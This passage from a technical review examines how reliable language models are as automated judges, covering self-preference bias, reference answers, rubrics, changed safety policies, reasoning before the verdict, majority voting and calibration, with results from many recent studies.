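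Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but stuck to them more often, most clearly in maths and factual knowledge. The cause may be a repeated error rather than favouritism, because a model that reaches the same wrong answer again while judging will choose whichever response contains it. Researchers could test this by showing the judge another model's response with the same mistake. If the judge preferred that response just as often, the problem would be the shared error rather than a preference for its own work.

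Open-ended requests have no correct answer to separate the two cases. Yang, Hu and colleagues instead compared responses of roughly equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). They collected responses from 20 models to 100 requests and had GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each one from 0 to 10. They treated two responses as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

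Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones from other models. Yang and colleagues counted a preference only if the judge chose the same response in both orders. They measured how often each judge chose a designated response when neither response was its own, and subtracted this baseline from how often it chose its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own response 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, so it favoured other models by 23 points.

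Overall, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no significant bias either way. Self-preference had no clear relationship with the quality of a model's responses. Yang and colleagues also tested how often each model recognised the better response when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Across the 20 models, this ability had a correlation of about 0.17 with self-preference. They write in their introduction that stronger models often have a larger bias, but their results give little support for this.

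The test may also have mismeasured some models' judging ability. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both capable reasoning models, scored 51% and 55%, close to random guessing, on pairs with large differences in quality. Yang and colleagues classify them as incompetent judges, but they more likely scored poorly because the test required a one-letter answer, which didn't suit models that normally reason at length.

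Subtracting the baseline also does not remove every effect of a judge's general preferences, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. If a judge favors long responses and also writes them, it will often choose its own response for its length, while in the baseline comparisons the designated response is no longer than the other on average. The judge would then seem to prefer its own work even if it favored only the length. The measure also depends on the two scoring models, whose scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably not equal.

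Yang and colleagues asked four models that strongly favoured their own responses to judge which response was better on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and then took a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, so the method may do much less for other models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform bias in a study of medical answers that included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Every judge favoured its own answers, even judges whose answers ranked among the worst. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. This comparison accounts for quality better than Yang and colleagues' method, because any merit that the other judges also recognise cancels out. But it can't separate favouritism from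 taste, since a model may write the kind of answer that it rates more highly than other judges do.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether self-preference is universal, but they used different models, tasks and measures. Both found that the size of self-preference varies a lot from judge to judge. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge has the same bias as an earlier one, or correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount.

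Excluding a model's own answers from those it judges may not be enough to prevent bias if it also favours answers from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested for such favouritism in judges that can process images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with a different Qwen-based model, the judge favoured the other model's answers. If each pairing were equally likely to show favouritism or not, nine or more would show it about 7% of the time. The result is only suggestive, especially since the same few models appear in several pairings.

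## Experiments that change what the judge is told: facts, reference answers and criteria

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because it applies the wrong standard. To separate these causes, researchers can keep the judge, the question and the answer being judged the same and change one part of the prompt. For example, they can add the correct answer, explain a term or rewrite the criteria.

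### Reference answers for questions the judge can and cannot solve

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested five judges with and without a reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, each with a worked answer, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each response three times as correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the human marks also showed which questions each judge could solve.

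In the pairwise test, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's choices and the human marks.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
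| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. A correct reference raised kappa on these questions by at least 0.42 for every judge. The questions and responses were the same in both conditions, so difficulty can't explain the improvement.

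However, difficulty can explain part of the gap between solved and missed questions. Some pairs also probably included the judge's own response, so a judge that prefers its own answers would do better on the questions it had solved. This may be one reason solving and judging look more closely linked here than in the partial correlations of Lin and colleagues.

A reference answer can also reduce judging to comparing two numbers. For example, a question is about the cost of a telephone lease in a company's 2023 accounts, and the reference gives $7,875. The experiment therefore shows that the judges judged less well because they lacked the right answer, but not whether they didn't know an accounting rule or made an arithmetic mistake. Giving them the rule without the calculation would help to distinguish these two causes.

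Correct references also helped when the judges marked single responses. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it had missed, but only from 0.46 to 0.59 on those it had solved. The lower kappa with references on solved questions probably doesn't mean GPT-4o judged them worse, since other models are likely to have solved them too and kappa tends to be low when nearly all responses are correct.

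### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also had people edit the references to give a wrong answer in the same style. On questions GPT-4o could solve, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. When the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed were correct, kappa was 0.61. The difference between 0.61 and 0.69 is within the margin of error, so having experts check a model's answers may work nearly as well as having them write new ones.

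Reference answers are sometimes wrong in practice. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

However, a judge that follows a wrong reference should disagree with the experts. If the reference gives the lease cost as $8,000, the judge has to reject every response that gives the correct figure of $7,875. Krumdick and colleagues found a few cases where a judge identified the error and didn't follow the reference. Those judges were more accurate but less faithful to the reference, and which of these a developer prefers depends on how much they trust the references.

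Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, directly tested whether judges follow the reference they are given. They replaced correct references with different answers and told 13 judges to mark responses against the reference provided. A judge should then accept a response that matches the replacement and reject one that gives the original answer. A judge that gave the same verdict every time would score 50%.

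Many judges did worse than that. On a set of science questions, replacing each reference answer with a random one of the same type, such as another person's name, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 96.0% to 36.2% and that of GPT-4o from 98.5% to 49.8%. The losses were worst when the response matched the substituted reference, so the judges were rejecting answers that agreed with the reference they had been given.

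The judges could compare an answer with a reference, since a judge's accuracy barely changed when the replacement was its own wrong answer to the question. They had more trouble when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and less trouble with facts that change quickly. This suggests that they ignored references that contradicted their own confident answers. Knowledge can therefore make a judge worse at marking against a reference, for instance when the reference is up to date and the judge's knowledge is not.

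Ignoring the reference answer was sometimes reasonable. A random replacement might name someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, and a careful person would suspect a mistake in the answer key. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions and 8 to 13 points on the other three datasets.

Lee and colleagues' own results suggest that the problem is not a fundamental limitation of language-model judges, although they call it one. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. On the science questions with random replacements, a version of Qwen3 30B that reasons at length lost 14 points, while the ordinary version lost 49. Prompting helped less. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the same test from 49 points to 34.

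### A weak judge with a reference against a strong one without

Krumdick and colleagues found that a weak judge with a good reference could beat a strong judge without one. Qwen2.5 7B with correct references had a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had solved and 0.63 on those it had missed. GPT-4o without references had 0.78 and 0.30. The two models missed different questions, so these figures cover different sets, but they report that the small model with references could also beat the stronger one without them on the same responses. Ability still mattered, because GPT-4o was much better than Qwen when both had references.

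In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin (2026) found almost no difference between cheap and expensive judges that had a marking scheme. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and marked the answers. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks.

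For 12 of the questions, Jhen-Ke Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme. Lin measured agreement between judges by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Without the official answer or the criteria, agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.63 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. Judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the original marks. Judges still separated good answers from bad on a maths question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves, but the spread of scores shrank to about a third on questions where they needed the answer key. We would expect this if a judge without a reference has to solve the question first.

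The study has no human markers, so it shows that the judges agreed but not whether they were right. The judges did give blank sheets zero and the official answers 99% of full marks, but most real answers fall between those extremes. The "cheap" judges are also recent models, probably far more capable than Qwen2.5 7B, so the two studies don't really conflict.

A judge also needs more ability when it has to make finer distinctions. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that both had the correct answer and labeled 330 responses as correct, incomplete or incorrect. On a lenient count that accepted "incomplete" as well as "correct", Llama matched human labels 84.4% of the time and Claude 83.9%. On a strict count, Llama matched them 54.2% of the time and Claude 68.7%. The smaller model could apparently identify responses that were at least partly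 correct, but was worse at detecting missing details.

A judge with a reference can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that the raters called correct and accepted about 3% of those they called incorrect. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required. The study didn't test the judge without references, so we can't tell how much of this strictness came from having one.

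### References for tasks with many good answers

A reference is less useful when many answers would be good. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Showing the reference summary alone was no better than showing neither text. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. References helped on questions with a single answer, as in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

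A judge needs the source documents to evaluate summaries and other answers based on them. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

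On a benchmark of factual errors, giving three judges the source document raised their balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source scored about 19 points higher than the best judge without it. General ability does not give a judge knowledge of what a particular document says. Kumar and colleagues also found that the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, so the judge may need only a few well-chosen passages.

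A judge that is given the source may still use it poorly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes ContextualJudgeBench as a benchmark that asks judges to assess responses against a supplied context, which serves as the reference. Alloula and colleagues cite a best score of barely 55%, by OpenAI's o1. That is close to chance if guessing scores 50%, but well above chance if the benchmark counts contradictory verdicts as errors, as JudgeBench does.

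### Explaining new slang and events

Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges can use a fact they lacked once they are given it, if the fact doesn't reveal the verdict. They collected 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data. One request asks why everyone online is writing "learn Chinese", a taunt implying that a bad player will soon have to play in China. Each of 13 judges decided whether the requests were safe, with and without a short explanation of the unfamiliar term.

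The explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06. With them, Command A and Llama 3.1 70B caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a short explanation could sometimes replace a more capable judge. Explanations from other requests made little difference, which suggests that the judges benefited from the information itself and not just from a longer prompt.

Alloula and colleagues describe the gain as a 10% increase, which implies that average F1 rose only from about 0.60 to 0.66. The judges therefore still made many errors after learning what the terms meant. The change in F1 ranged from a gain of 0.09 for GPT-OSS to a slight loss for Qwen3. With only 61 unsafe requests, a single verdict can change F1 by about 0.01, so the average is more informative than any one judge's result.

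Explanations of regional terms did not consistently help judges on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Only about half of these requests needed local knowledge, and the judges probably had much of it already. In both datasets, judges changed their verdicts more often when the request contained rarer words. Explanations help most when the judge doesn't know the term, so a developer who wants to use them has to find out which terms the judge doesn't know.

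### Recognising an answer that follows instructions

"Following instructions" can mean several things for a judge. It can write a letter of under 100 words when asked to, recognise whether another model's letter is under 100 words, or obey a rubric that says to ignore length even though it would normally prefer the shorter letter. IFEval measures only the first of these abilities, and its scores did not predict safety judging in Alloula and colleagues' tests.

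The benchmark LLMBar tests whether a judge can recognize which of two responses follows an instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) built many of the harder pairs by starting with an instruction and a weaker model's response that followed it, then finding a similar but different instruction and having a stronger model respond to that one. The stronger model's response tends to look more polished, but it answers the wrong request.

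Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on these adversarial pairs, so the polish probably misled them. GPT-4 did best but scored well below human experts. Better prompts improved its score by 10%. These are old models, and Alloula and colleagues cite LLMBar among the benchmarks on which powerful judges now agree closely with people.

*RubricEval* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if a response meets one particular requirement. GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 still struggled on the difficult cases. Judges did better when they checked one requirement at a time than when they checked a whole list.

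### Obeying a changed policy

To test obedience, researchers have to give the judge a standard it would not have chosen, whereas tests of recognition usually apply one it already shares. Alloula and colleagues did this by changing their safety policy. The original policy counted a request as unsafe if, for example, it promoted hatred, but not if it asked for neutral information. One variant counted everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. A stricter variant counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

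On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the original policy had barely changed their accuracy. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem because, with the usual policy, a judge that ignores the instructions looks the same as one that reads them.

Alloula and colleagues attribute this to strong priors about what is unsafe, which the judges acquired in training. As a control, the researchers defined "unsafe" as any mention of a ball sport. Most judges applied this rule to texts about sports and other harmless topics with more than 95% accuracy, so they could follow an unusual definition. But on dangerous requests, which the rule classed as safe because they didn't mention a ball sport, Tiny Aya and the Claude models were wrong 15% to 45% of the time.

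They then removed the word "unsafe" and asked the judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2 under the same policies. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies as before. This supports the explanation, because training had not taught the judges what belongs in "category 1".

Besides changing the labels, the new prompt stated for each topic exactly which requests belonged in which category. The original prompt described severity levels and left the judge to connect them to a verdict, so some of the improvement could come from clearer wording. Changing more verdicts also didn't always make them more accurate. For the two changed policies, neutral labels raised balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, by up to 11 points, but in one they lowered it from 68% to 49%.

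How closely a judge followed a new policy was not significantly related to its accuracy under the original one. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most adaptable judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Developers may have trained some models to resist instructions that call dangerous content safe, so a judge that resists a new safety policy might still follow an unusual essay rubric.

### Obeying and using a rubric

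*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests obedience outside safety by reversing a rubric's numbers while keeping the descriptions, so that if 5 meant "excellent" before, 1 now does. Once the scores are converted back, an obedient judge's verdicts should be unchanged, apart from small random differences between runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversal never improved agreement, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest losses on three of the benchmarks. The judges seem to associate high numbers with good answers regardless of the rubric. A person might also make mistakes with a reversed scale, so some of the loss may come from confusion rather than a preference for the usual meaning.

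Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested whether judges need a rubric. They asked models to give scores from 1 to 5 to summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems. They compared a general request to rate quality, a request that named a criterion such as coherence, and a full rubric that described each score. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, naming the criterion raised the correlation with human scores from 0.414 to 0.468, while the full rubric raised it only to 0.469.

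Full rubrics helped some smaller models more. Llama 3 8B improved from 0.294 with the criterion's name to 0.352 with the rubric, although Phi-3 Medium got worse. Rubrics also helped more on stories, where people had rated qualities such as surprise, than on news summaries. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 already had most of the information in the rubric. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if GPT-4 had ignored the rubric. Telling these explanations apart requires a rubric that conflicts with the judge's usual standard.

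In another condition of Jhen-Ke Lin's experiment, the judges saw the official answer but not the criteria. Agreement between judges hardly changed, at 0.888 against 0.880. However, for nine of the 12 questions, the judge could infer much of what the criteria said from the official answer. The other three were essays and had no official answer. We can therefore conclude little from this result about tasks with no correct answer, where criteria are most likely to matter. Even with a 26-level rubric, the judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same marks, and without human markers it isn't clear whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

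Criteria may help a judge avoid false alarms more than they help it find errors, because a judge that doesn't know what the writer had to do can object to almost anything. When Kumar and colleagues varied several inputs separately, the source accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.6 per error-free answer.

How a judge applies a rubric can also matter as much as the rubric's content. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested RULERS, a method that fixes the interpretation of the criteria in advance, ties each score to evidence in the text and adjusts the results to human raters' scale. Agreement with human scores improved in most of the tests, and scores changed less when the researchers reworded the rubric or reordered its criteria. The judge models stayed the same, so some of their apparent weakness came from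 how they were asked to use the rubric.

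## Experiments on reasoning before the verdict

Unlike reference answers and criteria, which give a judge information it may lack, reasoning adds no outside information. Switching it on and off in the same model therefore tests whether working through a problem improves the verdict. Many recent models allow this because they have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

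### JudgeBench scores with and without reasoning

Tan and colleagues first tried a mild version of this test with GPT-4o. One prompt asked only which response was better. Another told GPT-4o to write its own answer and analyse both responses first, which raised its JudgeBench score from 50.9% to 56.6%. With the longer prompt, the first models trained to reason at length did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%. Tan and colleagues also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort (scores in percent):

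| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, written analysis first | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 80.9 |

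The o3-mini rows are the most informative because only the reasoning effort changes. Going from low to high effort added 20 points on reasoning puzzles and 17 on coding, though the coding gain comes from just seven pairs. It added less than 5 points on knowledge and maths.

Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. Under their rule, a judge that chose for reasons unrelated to correctness would score 50% only if its choices were consistent.

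By November 2026, scores were much higher. Subramanian measured 84.4% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning off and 93.1% with it on, and 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Subramanian averaged scores across the two orders instead of counting contradictory verdicts as errors. GPT-5.6 gave contradictory verdicts on 9.7% of pairs without reasoning and 1.4% with it. If these counted as errors, it would score between 75% and 84% without reasoning and about 92% or 93% with it, so reasoning would add at least 7 points and perhaps as many as 18.

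Even without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scores far above GPT-4o's 50.9% on JudgeBench. Much of the progress on the benchmark since 2024 therefore came from better models and not from reasoning at the time of judging, although training models to reason may have improved the verdicts they give without reasoning first.

The newest scores still range widely, but the top models have similar scores. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested 15 language models and decision models on JudgeBench. Scores ranged from 64.0% for GPT-4.1 mini to 93.1% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In Subramanian's test, the scores of GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 differ by about six pairs out of 350.

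Scores can differ by more than this when researchers run the same judge differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4% on JudgeBench at low reasoning effort in Li and colleagues' test, and about 96% in Norman and colleagues' test. The two studies differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reasoning effort, but a JudgeBench score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

More reasoning may also bring diminishing returns. Subramanian limited Qwen3.5 4B's reasoning to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On 63% of JudgeBench pairs, the model reached the limit and had to give a verdict before it finished reasoning. Those verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% when it finished. The unfinished cases were probably harder, so cutting the reasoning short seems to have lowered accuracy only slightly.

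### Gains by subject

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking off and on. RewardBench's "reasoning" category consists of maths and code. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
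| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

In Jayarao and colleagues' results, thinking helped more on maths and code than on hard chat at every model size, though only barely for the 4B model. These results don't support their statement that hard chat consistently shows the largest gap. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking, so reasoning did not make up for a lack of basic ability.

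A high starting score explains some of the small gains, but not the one on safety. For the 4B model, thinking removed about five sixths of the errors on maths and code, but only about a fifth of those on safety. A written safety rubric did much better, raising accuracy to 95.3% without thinking. This makes sense if the judge mainly struggles to know which policy to apply, which it can't work out by reasoning about the response.

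*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, including JudgeBench. Judgments of maths and coding improved the most for the extra computation, while judgments of safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse.

The pattern also holds for a much stronger model, except on code. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 score 16 answers to each question and measured how often its top choice was correct. Reasoning raised this rate from 75.3% to 94.5% on competition maths and from 61.6% to 87.5% on graduate-level science, but only from 82.0% to 84.6% on instruction following. The rate fell from 85.1% to 80.4% on short programs, though with 60 questions per subject, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

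Reasoning did not improve GPT-5.6's agreement with people about helpfulness. Its scores for 300 responses had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning also did little to stop irrelevant changes of tone from affecting the model's verdicts. When the better response had an angry tone but the same substance, GPT-5.6 kept its original verdict only 9% of the time without reasoning and 14% with it.

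One result for conversations, however, favors reasoning. *SLMJury* compared small judges' scores for 80 conversations with scores from two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning had the highest rank correlation of all the judges, at 0.57, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. But because the standard was the larger models' scores, Phi-4-Reasoning may simply share more of their preferences. The two Phi-4 models also differ in training, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of one model with thinking on and off.

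### Judging single steps

A judge can also check each step of a solution. In ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 maths solutions, the judge must find the first incorrect step or report that there is none. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) scored judges with an F1 measure that penalises missed errors, false alarms and pointing to the wrong step.

When the judges read the whole solution at once, Qwen2.5 32B scored 45.0 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 61.2. A 32B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 75.5. Neither 32B model was trained specifically as a judge, so skills learned for solving problems seem to carry over to finding errors. But the two models differ in training as well as in how long they reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning before the verdict.

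Having the same models judge each step in a separate call isolated the effect of reasoning better, because it forced them to reason more about the solution. This raised the DeepSeek-trained model's score from 75.5 to 78.6 and the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B's from 45.0 to 60.0. The larger gain for the ordinary model suggests that it had been skipping checks it could do.

Better judging also improved the selection of final answers. With the same total computation, choosing among 8 answers with a reasoning judge was 4.3 to 6.6 points better than choosing among 64 with judges that output only a score. The reasoning judges combined scores for individual steps with a score for the whole answer.

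### Pooling repeated verdicts

Another way to use more computation is to sample several verdicts and take a majority vote. In the ProcessBench experiment, eight votes raised the DeepSeek-trained model's score from 75.5 to 77.8, slightly less than judging each step separately did with a similar amount of computation. Doing both raised it to 82.8. The gain from voting alone was much larger for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, which went from 50.9 to 71.5.

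Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so QwQ-32B-Preview's single verdicts were probably inconsistent. Voting can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, which may be why pooling quick verdicts helped little in Jayarao and colleagues' study. For Qwen3 4B, pooling added less than one point on maths and code at three times the computation, while thinking added 19 points at about two and a half times.

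Different models can make the same errors. If three judges with 89% accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. When *SLMJury* combined its best judges in groups of three, voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. The judges must have made mostly the same mistakes, or disagreed with the same faulty labels. Having them debate lowered accuracy in every configuration tested.

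Pooling can also use the judge's probabilities, as Kwok and colleagues do when they average scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges scoring responses this way did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The proposed explanation is that a chain of reasoning commits the judge to one line of argument. The judge's probabilities then concentrate on one score, and the average loses information about how uncertain the judge was. Sampling several chains should restore some of that information, but it requires more compute.

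The smaller models in that study still relied heavily on reasoning when choosing between two responses. A developer who wants fine-grained scores from a small judge may therefore do best to have it score without reasoning and average the results, but the same judge may need to reason when it compares responses directly.

### When reasoning misleads the judge

In Zhang and colleagues' examples, reasoning was mostly redundant when the better response was obvious. It made judgments worse when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the task. These are selected cases, so they show how reasoning can fail but not how often it does.

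The reasoning in an answer can also mislead a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges often accepted wrong answers because the reasoning was fluent. Strong judges used the reasoning more selectively, but high-quality chains that led to a wrong answer still misled them. Checking a chain is harder than checking a final answer because the judge has to verify every step, so seeing the reasoning can make a weak judge less accurate.

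Some strong models seem to need written reasoning less than other models do. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that were told to give a verdict without an explanation. Most became less consistent, but on hard comparisons a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, so those judges may have been consistently wrong.

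### Solving the problem again or inspecting the answer

Reasoning might help because the judge solves the problem again and compares answers, or because it inspects the given answer more carefully. Subramanian's experiment with reference answers helps separate these explanations. GPT-5.6, with reasoning on, wrote a short answer to each JudgeBench question without seeing the two responses. Fourteen decision models, which give verdicts without reasoning, then checked whether each response agreed with that answer.

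Without the reference, the decision models scored 67% to 85%. With it, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6's 93.1% as a reasoning judge. Reasoning about the question alone was therefore enough to produce nearly the whole gain. This shows that reasoning judges could get most of their advantage on JudgeBench just by solving the question, though it doesn't prove that they do.

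Code is an exception. With the reference, the small decision model Kev-4B came close to Opus 5.5 on maths (91%) and reasoning puzzles (93%), but it scored only 79% on coding, where Opus 5.5 scored 98%. A correct program may not resemble the reference, so the judge has to examine the program itself.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. Both scored 99% to 100% on code pairs where the bug was visible in the text. JEV scored 21 points lower on JudgeBench's coding problems, where the judge has to trace what the program does, and 28 points lower on logic puzzles. The two were about level on chat and on refusals of harmful requests. The models differ in much more than reasoning, so only the contrast between kinds of task is informative about the effect of reasoning.

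*SLMJury* ran the reverse experiment, giving judges the correct answer and varying how much they reasoned. On maths, 8 of 13 judges did better when limited to a verdict of at most ten tokens than when allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. We would expect this if reasoning normally helps judges by finding the answer. However, the short prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, and the score depended only on whether that answer was correct. Judges that reasoned may have lost points for rejecting solutions that had a faulty step but a correct final answer.

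On general tasks, reasoning helped 8 of the 13 judges even though they were given the correct answer. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on questions about which noun a pronoun refers to. The researchers say such questions are hard to answer in ten tokens, but the judge only had to compare two answers. It may have relied on its own reading of the sentence instead, as the judges studied by Lee and colleagues did when they ignored references they disagreed with.

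Solving the problem again is less useful when a judge checks its own work, because it may repeat its mistake. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on checking their own solutions to very hard maths problems. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would only have matched the share written correctly, so the models did catch some of their own errors. But where fewer than half the steps were correct, random guessing would also have exceeded that share, so the comparison probably makes checking look easier than it is.

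*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) found self-checking too weak to act on. A model was less than twice as likely to approve its own answer when it was correct as when it was wrong. If 60% of its answers are correct, fewer than 75% of those it approves will be correct. A stronger model did much better at choosing among the same answers, but it could presumably also solve more of the problems. Comparing its choices with its own direct solutions would show how much it gained from inspecting the answers.

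## Measurements of confidence: calibration and consistency

A judge that is often wrong can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. A developer can then accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. The developer can also look for unreliable verdicts with consistency tests, which check whether the judge contradicts itself.

### Calibration, ranking and the threshold

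Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%), and it states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts:

calibration error = 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points

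A low calibration error does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. This judge is right 67% of the time, so stating 67% confidence in every verdict would bring its calibration error to zero, but nobody could then tell which verdicts to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and this judge scores about 0.61.

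A model's confidence in its own answer to a question can differ from its confidence in a verdict on another model's answer. For example, a model that can't give a composer's birth year can still reject "2150" with high confidence.

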